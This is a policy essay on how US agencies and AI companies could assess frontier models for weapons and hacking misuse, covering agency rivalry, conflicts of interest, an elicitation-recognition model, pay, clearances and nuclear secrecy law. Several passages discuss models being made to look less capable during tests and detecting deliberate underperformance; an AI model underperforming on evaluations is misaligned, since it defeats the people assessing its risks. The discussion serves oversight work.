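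The rival plan came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. It proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. Security officials argued that intelligence agencies should assess any model that could find and exploit software flaws as well as Mythos. This view assumes that knowledge of threats is scarcer than engineering skill, and that a new centre could hire or borrow enough engineers. The Director of National Intelligence's office mostly coordinates other agencies, so the centre would have had to bring in nearly all its machine learning expertise.

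The plan would have given the intelligence agencies money and influence. Commerce Department officials, who stood to lose CAISI's main role, objected that companies would cooperate less with spy agencies and that other countries would see the tests as a weapons programme. Less cooperation would also give the agencies less access to the companies' expertise. When a score looks implausibly low, the quickest way to resolve the problem is often to ask the developer's engineers, who may be reluctant to talk openly to an intelligence agency.

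People in Washington disagree about which agency has the staff for the work. Some of those who spoke to Gold said only CAISI was properly staffed for it, while VandeHei wrote the same of the NSA. These accounts probably reflect different loyalties, and different ideas of whether the job is mainly to break into networks or to compare models fairly.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, proposed using both the NSA and CAISI. In a June 2026 letter to the White House, he praised the NSA's cyber security expertise and CAISI's standing with AI developers, and asked the administration to let the two work together and to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Budd, 2026). Much of his case concerns the benefit to American AI companies and researchers. His proposal fits the evidence about expertise better than either of the other plans, because neither body has shown that it can do the whole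 job alone.

Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to another department, Transformer reports. A move to the Energy Department would put CAISI's testers close to the weapons laboratories and their computers. The testers might then get clearances and work beside domain experts more easily, but they could lose some of the AI companies' trust.

By the autumn, influence had shifted towards the White House and the intelligence agencies. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that in October Trump put Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary. The force gives Clayton a larger part in AI policy, but it is not the evaluation centre that the cyber director's office had proposed, and moving officials and authority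 between offices doesn't add staff who can test models.

### Whether an agency can judge a company that helps it

An agency that depends on a company's engineers may be unable to judge the company's models independently. For example, six engineers might set up the NSA's test of their own employer's next model. They would choose the scaffold and the token budget, and decide which failed runs to attribute to technical faults and repeat. Small, defensible choices could together keep the model just below the threshold for a covered frontier model, and NSA staff who could not have built the setup themselves might never notice.

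The agency may also have its own reasons to be lenient. If it uses the model to break into foreign networks, a finding that delays or restricts the model could disrupt its work. It could also lose the engineers if it quarrels with the company.

A company can easily make its model look less capable than it is, but not more capable. If Anthropic's engineers get a model to complete a simulated attack it has never seen, the model can carry out that attack. A high score from a company's own engineers is therefore believable, and it is often what a misuse assessment most needs. An agency should distrust a low score from them until another team has tried to get a higher one.

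CAISI, UK AISI or a rival company could be that team. A rival would have a commercial reason to look hard, as Anthropic did when it tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. It may exaggerate what it finds, but the agency can check an alleged success by repeating the test.

The engineers reported to be at the NSA were there to make Mythos perform as well as possible in operations, so they had good reason to draw out its full capabilities. They would have a conflict of interest if they were also asked to judge whether their employer's model was safe to release. In the nuclear classifier project, the NNSA decided which signs were dangerous and Anthropic built the software, so the company did not set the standard for its own product.

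A second team checking a test needs a version of the model without safeguards, and only the developer can supply one for a closed model. The civilian institutes are also not fully independent of the companies they test, since they rely on voluntary access and have hired from those companies. If two teams report very different scores, someone at the agency has to read the transcripts and decide which is right. Borrowed engineers can do most of the testing, but an agency with no staff able to make that judgment will have to trust one of the teams.

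## Which gap is harder to close

Two shortages limit misuse assessments. Security agencies are short of people who can run, test, modify and forecast the newest AI models. AI companies and civilian institutes lack specialist knowledge of weapons and attacks, some of it classified, so they may not realise when a model has produced something dangerous. How hard a gap is to close depends on the time, money and changes in the law it would take. A gap that would take ten years to close may still not be urgent, because urgency depends on how many more dangers assessors would catch if it were closed.

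### Which gap lets more dangers through

A simple model shows what urgency depends on. Suppose an AI model has one dangerous ability. Let e be the chance that a test draws it out, and r the chance that the reviewers recognise it as dangerous when they see it. The chance of catching it is:

e × r

A weapons laboratory with excellent chemists but little experience of AI models might have an e of 0.5 and an r of 0.8. It would then catch the danger 40% of the time. An AI company with the opposite strengths, an e of 0.8 and an r of 0.5, would also catch it 40% of the time, but it would need help with chemistry rather than with AI models.

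| | Weapons laboratory (e = 0.5, r = 0.8) | AI company (e = 0.8, r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| With perfect recognition | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| With perfect elicitation | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Perfect elicitation adds r(1 − e) to the chance of catching the danger, and perfect recognition adds e(1 − r). The difference is r − e, so a team gains more by perfecting whichever skill is weaker. Teams can also pool their skills, which doesn't require anyone to learn a new one. If the laboratory's chemists reviewed the output of the company's test, they would catch the danger 64% of the time.

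In practice, improvements are usually small. For the laboratory, raising e from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.08 to e × r, while raising r from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.05. So it should work on elicitation first, unless raising e by 0.1 costs more than 1.6 times as much as raising r by 0.1.

The model assumes that e and r are independent and that each depends on one kind of knowledge, but in practice they overlap. If nobody on the team knows which production step defeats most poisoners, nobody will test it, and e will be zero however good the scaffold is. The model also leaves out false alarms. A team that called every result dangerous would have an r of 1, but its assessments would be useless.

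The numbers here are invented, but an agency could estimate its own. It could estimate r by mixing answers it knows to be dangerous into a batch for its reviewers and counting how many of those they flag. Estimating e is harder, because nobody knows everything a new model can do. The agency could start with models that other teams have already tested thoroughly and count how many of the known abilities its own tests draw out.

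### Where the expertise is

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 study published by LawAI, a legal research institute, examines how the US government could bring in outside AI experts within days or weeks of a crisis. It concludes that most people with the necessary skills work outside government, with the highest concentration in private companies. CAISI, DARPA and the national laboratories have some, but usually in small teams with too much to do. People with world-class expertise in both AI and a field such as cyber security or biology are "exceedingly rare".

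The study draws on public documents and interviews with current and former officials and outside experts. One interviewee said the cyber agencies were acutely short of staff who can manage projects combining AI and cyber security. Another thought the national laboratories had more AI expertise than people generally realise, though they too had trouble recruiting.

Interviews like these help explain why posts stay empty, but they cannot show how many qualified people an agency has. LawAI acknowledges that only the government can fully assess its own gaps, and that secrecy makes the NSA's talent hard to estimate. The officials who agreed to talk may also have been unusually worried about the subject. Because the study was designed to map AI expertise, it provides little evidence of how badly AI companies lack weapons knowledge. It therefore gives good evidence that the agencies have a gap,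 but only weakly supports the claim that this gap is larger than the companies'.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI*, reports have found that the Defense Department cannot identify which of its staff have AI skills or accurately identify which posts need them.

### Pay

The law caps ordinary federal salaries at level IV of the pay scale for senior officials, which is $197,200 in *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) from OPM, the federal personnel office. Experienced specialists can reach that limit quickly. The top three steps of the highest grade are at the cap in *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), the Dallas-area pay table of the NRC, the nuclear regulator. Senior scientific and technical posts can pay up to $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026).

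AI companies pay far more than the federal government. Anthropic's average compensation cost per employee was $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, according to its updated prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). That is about $1.28 million a year, and two months of it exceeds the top ordinary federal annual salary. At OpenAI, stock alone averaged $1.5 million per employee, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026).

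These averages cover all kinds of staff, and a few very large pay packages can raise them a lot, so a typical model tester probably earns less. Some good people also accept lower pay to work in public service. CAISI and UK AISI have recruited strong researchers on government salaries, although CAISI has had trouble keeping its senior people. METR and other nonprofits are a more realistic source of recruits than the companies, because their staff expect less money on average.

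Hiring thirty testers at Anthropic's average would cost the NSA roughly $38 million a year, a small sum next to the $9 billion request that the White House approved to get the spy agencies more computing power. The obstacle is the limit on each person's salary. NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities for technical AI staff. Even so, LawAI describes federal pay as having six-figure ceilings, while top researchers in industry can earn seven or even eight figures.

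Stock ownership is a separate problem. An official who owns shares in an AI company could profit from a decision about its models, so conflict-of-interest rules may require the official to sell the shares or stay out of the decision. Few people would sell stock in a fast-growing company for a six-month government job.

Companies face none of these limits when they hire domain experts. Anthropic can easily outbid a university or a weapons laboratory for a chemist. But a retired weapons designer is still bound by secrecy and can't tell the company what it most wants to know.

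### Security clearances and citizenship

Clearances slow the closing of both gaps. A machine learning engineer needs one to test a model on a weapons laboratory's secret questions, and a company's evaluator needs one to learn the secrets behind a threat. The published waiting times look inconsistent because they measure different things:

| What the figure covers | Top Secret | Secret | Cases counted |
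|---|---|---|---|
| Defence industry applicants, from start to finish | 243 days | 197 days | All |
| Whole government, from start to finish | 205 days | 92 days | Fastest 90% |
| Background investigation alone | 60 days | 40 days | Fastest 90% |

The figures in the top row come from a 2026 report by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances. The government-wide times come from the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026). The investigation times come from the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which groups cases by risk and includes Top Secret cases in the high-risk group.

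Investigations have become much faster, with the time for high-risk cases falling from 157 days to 60. For defence industry applicants, the longer wait is now for an official to decide whether to grant the clearance, which takes an average of 126 days for Top Secret.

If time horizons double every four months, they grow fourfold during the 243 days that an industry applicant waits for a Top Secret clearance. An engineer who is an expert on the newest models when she applies will have to keep practising during the wait to remain an expert. Getting access to the most sensitive intelligence takes longer. LawAI estimates that a Top Secret clearance with that access takes at least six months, and often close to a year or more.

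The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work on a preliminary decision, before the final one. However, only about half of agencies supplied recent data, and the figure covers far more than classified work. An engineer in this position could set up the scaffold and tune it on harmless chemistry problems while she waits for her clearance. How much else she could do depends on the agency, since some restrict temporary clearances so heavily that they are of little use.

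Citizenship is a harder limit for the agencies because only US citizens can hold a clearance, although the government can sometimes give others narrow access. Most people in the United States with doctorate-level AI skills were born abroad, according to IFP's *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025). The University of Virginia's National Security Policy Center (2026) found that international students earned nearly 60% of the country's AI-related doctorates over the past decade. Roughly 70% of Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers are foreign-born, according to Lawfare.

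The share can be even higher at the top of the field. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) notes that all 11 researchers Meta named when it launched its superintelligence laboratory were immigrants, seven of them born in China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, say American strength in AI is built on Chinese talent. Some of these people have become citizens, or will, but foreign relatives and contacts can still complicate a clearance. Past drug use can also complicate one, though some agencies overlook it after a few years while others hardly tolerate it.

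These figures probably overstate the problem for misuse testing. An agency needs a few dozen people who can draw out and interpret a model's behaviour, and many of them don't need a doctorate or experience inventing new models. LawAI suggests that safety researchers at nonprofits are more likely to be citizens than those at large technology companies, partly because small organisations can rarely afford to sponsor visas. It also notes that some good independent researchers have only a bachelor's degree, although government hiring rules may screen them out.

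Many AI company employees can't hold clearances, so a company can't count on being able to share classified information with its best evaluators. It would need a separate cleared team and an approved place for them to work.

### How quickly each kind of knowledge dates

Elicitation skills go out of date quickly. Token budgets that were large enough for hacking tests until late 2025 were too small for the newest models by March 2026. Someone who left an AI company in 2024 would know a lot about how models learn, but would have to relearn how to get the best performance from current agents.

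Government purchasing is badly suited to knowledge that changes this fast. According to LawAI, choosing a contractor under the ordinary federal rules can take up to two years. If time horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in that time. Contracts set up in advance are much better, because agencies can use them to order work within weeks.

Domain knowledge lasts longer than machine learning knowledge in most fields. German chemists discovered sarin in 1938, and its chemistry has not changed. Nor has the physics of the nuclear weapons the United States tested before 1992, although its laboratories have learned much more about how the weapons age. Biology changes faster, because the cost of making and editing DNA has fallen and new design tools keep appearing. Knowledge of a particular software flaw may lose most of its value once the owner patches it, but the methods criminals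 use to get into networks, such as using stolen passwords, change more slowly.

Rapid change also helps newcomers. Nobody has ten years' experience of testing language-model agents, so a capable engineer has less to catch up on than a novice in weapons chemistry does. However, the agency has to keep retraining its engineers, whereas a good set of chemistry questions may work for several generations of models if it stays secret and does not become too easy.

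### What people learn only by practice

Both kinds of expertise include knowledge that experts find hard to write down. In the 2000s the US nuclear weapons programme struggled to remake Fogbank, a warhead material it had last produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had trained scientists and plenty of money, but its anthrax attacks failed, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain.

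A good reviewer of dangerous answers needs some of this practical knowledge. Two recipes may look equally plausible to someone who has only read the literature, while a person who has done similar work knows which one will fail. These experts can't teach an AI engineer their trade in a few months, and some fields have very few of them.

But an assessment needs much less of their time than a weapons programme. A chemist who spends a week marking a model's answers and explaining the marks can help a company a great deal without teaching anyone to make the chemical. The engineers can't easily help the chemists in so short a time, because each new model has new faults and someone has to be there to notice them. Beginners can also practise faster in machine learning. They can run hundreds of harmless tests in a week, see what goes wrong and try again, while a novice in a biology laboratory may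 wait days for one result.

### The legal limits on sharing nuclear weapons data

In the United States, nuclear weapons have their own secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts data on their design, manufacture and use unless the government has released it. The restriction applies from the moment the information exists, even if a private person produced it from public sources, which is why people call such information "born secret". Someone who passes it on with reason to believe it will harm the United States can go to prison for up to ten years, or for life if they intended harm.

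This law is stricter than the rules for most other secrets. Most military and intelligence secrets are classified under presidential orders, and the agency that classified a fact can often declassify it. Restricted nuclear data can be declassified only through the Act's own process at the Energy Department, which also issues its own clearances. A company can't avoid these requirements by hiring a former weapons designer, signing a confidentiality agreement or paying more.

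Under the law, if a model combined public facts into a correct weapon design, its answer could be secret as soon as it appeared. An evaluator without a clearance might then have no lawful way to keep the transcript or show it to a colleague. It is unclear how far the law reaches in such a case. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that drew on public sources. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so the courts never settled the matter.

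A civilian company therefore has good reason not to try hard to draw nuclear weapons designs out of its own model. This lowers e as well as r. The obvious solution is to run the most serious tests inside a weapons laboratory, but the laboratory then needs people who are good at elicitation, so the problem moves to the agencies.

### How each kind of knowledge travels

Domain experts can share some of what they know with a company without explaining all the reasons for their judgements. They can write test questions, grade a model's answers, or list signs that a conversation is dangerous, as the NNSA did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

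Test questions are the easiest to share, but a question can reveal a secret. If a weapons laboratory asks how to solve a particular production problem, a reader learns that the problem matters. The laboratory can reduce this risk by mixing the important questions with many ordinary ones or by substituting harmless problems.

The agency can do all the marking inside its own secure network. An AI company sends in a model's answers, an expert or a second model marks them against secret information, and the company gets back only the result. The agency should return one overall score and limit how often a company may submit answers, because someone who could submit them freely might work out the secret from the marks. In principle, twenty yes-or-no marks are enough to pick one design out of a million.

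An accurate automatic grader for toxin recipes is also dangerous. If it leaked, a hostile group could use its scores as rewards in reinforcement learning to train a model to write better recipes. The agency would have to protect the grader as carefully as the knowledge it used to build it.

Some machine learning expertise can be shared as software. UK AISI publishes Inspect, its program for running evaluations, for free, and a weapons laboratory could install it on a secure network. This saves months of engineering. But a new user can still set the token limit too low or miss a fault in the scaffold, and the software may need changes to work with newer models.

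Training can supply some of the missing judgement. NSPM-11 requires an AI curriculum for national security staff that covers how to use AI systems properly and what the newest ones can and cannot do. That would help an official understand a test report, but not run the test. The memorandum doesn't mention removing a model's refusals or detecting deliberate underperformance.

Secondments are probably the best way to teach those skills, because the expert and the learner work through failed runs together. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres can lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable to four, and can keep paying their salaries. The LawAI study names METR among the organisations likely to qualify. Arranging a secondment usually takes three to six months. The Act excludes for-profit companies, including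 public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, so agencies need another route, such as a contract, to bring in company engineers.

AI agents that run tests could spread machine learning skill faster than any of these methods. An agency could copy one onto a classified network, and the agent would not need a salary or a clearance. The agency would still need people who can check the agent's work, but perhaps five instead of thirty.

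### The case that machine learning expertise is harder to supply

The best argument for this view is that the agencies would have to keep closing the gap. A weapons expert's questions can stay useful for years, but testers soon become much less useful if they stop practising on new models. The agencies would be trying to keep these testers while companies offered them several times the pay. Employers that wanted government contracts would be especially keen to hire testers with a clearance and experience of frontier models.

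An agency without experts also has trouble hiring them. A personnel officer can check a chemist's degrees and career, but may not be able to tell an excellent model tester from someone who has only used chatbots a lot. Interviewees told LawAI that government hiring often relies on traditional credentials, which some of the best AI researchers lack. The Department of Homeland Security did hire roughly 50 people for an AI corps in 2024, but a number of them had left by late 2025.

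Outside help, including the planned expert reserve, can't fully replace an agency's own experts. Contractors may test models and give advice, but federal guidance reserves the final judgement for officials and requires agencies to keep staff who can evaluate the contractors' work. Even if the NSA hired a better contractor, it would still need someone on staff who can tell a good test from a bad one.

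The companies also hold knowledge that no agency can gain by recruiting. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief data scientist, describes AI as a technology the United States government "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He sees NSPM-11 as an attempt to manage this dependence by bringing testing into the agencies. Even a very good government team would learn about a new training method after the company that invented it, so its forecasts and its guesses about what fine-tuning could add would tend to be late.

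### The case that weapons knowledge is harder to supply

If the NSA made testers a priority, Congress could raise their pay, and the agency could train them on models that anyone can buy. But AI companies can't buy legal access to nuclear weapons data. They may also be unable to judge how much they are missing. An engineer who is bad at drawing out a model's capabilities can find out by comparing her scores with other teams', but a company that doesn't know about a secret production step can't tell from its scores that its test left the step out.

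Agencies can avoid several hiring obstacles by retraining existing staff. A physicist at a weapons laboratory is already a citizen with a clearance and has accepted the pay. Horizon argues that people who know only one of the relevant fields are also badly needed if they are willing to learn another quickly, though it runs fellowships that place such people in government. There are many possible trainees. The defence industry alone has about 984,000 people enrolled in the government's continuous checks on cleared staff, according to ClearanceJobs. If one in a thousand could become a competent tester, that would be nearly a thousand people.

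The same shortcut hardly works in the other direction. A company can teach an engineer which chemicals are dangerous, but not the practical judgement that a weapons chemist gains over 20 years. Machine learning skill is also becoming easier to replace as models write their own tools and correct more of their own mistakes. An AI system can learn elicitation from public examples, but it should not have access to secret weapons data outside a classified network.

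AI evaluators seldom need all of the secret knowledge, which weakens this argument. They need to know whether a particular answer is dangerous, and a cleared expert can often tell them that without explaining why. The retraining plan has a weakness too, because the physicist would need regular practice on new models and experienced colleagues to learn from, and could leave after two years for a company that pays several times as much.

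For most threats, the agencies' lack of machine learning expertise is probably the harder gap to close in practice. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Weapons knowledge seems harder to share in full, but an assessment can usually work with a narrow part of it. Every assessment needs current skill with models, which seems harder to maintain.

### How the answer varies by threat

| Threat | Domain knowledge | Who or what can recognise success | Gap that is probably harder to close |
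|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Mostly public or commercial, apart from undisclosed flaws and intelligence on targets | Often a computer program | Machine learning expertise in the agencies |
| Nuclear | Weapons designs restricted by law | Cleared experts | Weapons knowledge at AI companies and institutes |
| Biological | Mostly open science, but practical laboratory skill matters | Experienced biologists, often slowly | Unclear: few people know both fields |
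| Chemical | Much of the basic chemistry public, some production details secret | Experienced chemists | Practical weapons knowledge, for the hardest steps |

For hacking, AI companies can hire skilled hackers from a large private security industry. A test environment can often show whether an attack worked, so r is close to 1 and the chance of catching a danger depends almost entirely on e. CAISI and UK AISI have published useful hacking results without the NSA's secrets. The NSA could contribute knowledge of undisclosed software flaws and realistic military networks, which matter most when the attacker is a foreign state. The LawAI study found that the government has strong cyber talent but relatively few people with both cyber and AI skills, which also suggests that the agencies mainly lack skill with models.

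For nuclear weapons, an AI company can elicit a model's answers well but can't fully judge them. The practical remedy is to take the model and a few good testers into a weapons laboratory, where an assessment can go ahead even though the company still lacks the secrets. A small permanent team might be enough, because only a few companies build frontier models and making bomb fuel remains a huge industrial task that a model can't do for a terrorist group.

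Secrecy matters less in biology because universities and companies employ most of the experts. OpenAI, for example, turned to SecureBio for help with its gpt-oss tests and did not need a weapons laboratory. It is harder to find people who understand both experiments and models well enough to design a fair uplift study. One of LawAI's interviewees said the government was continuing to lose such people, though some remain at NIST and the national laboratories. Recognising a dangerous answer can also take a long time if the only convincing check is an experiment, so better elicitation alone might just leave biologists with more answers waiting to be judged.

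Chemical weapons fall between the nuclear and biological cases. A company can find many chemists who know how to scale up an ordinary industrial process, and they can judge much of a model's advice. But few people have practical experience of making and stabilising nerve agents, and most of them work or used to work for governments. A company could have its own chemists assess the model's answers about the early steps and send only those about the last few to a defence laboratory such as Porton Down.
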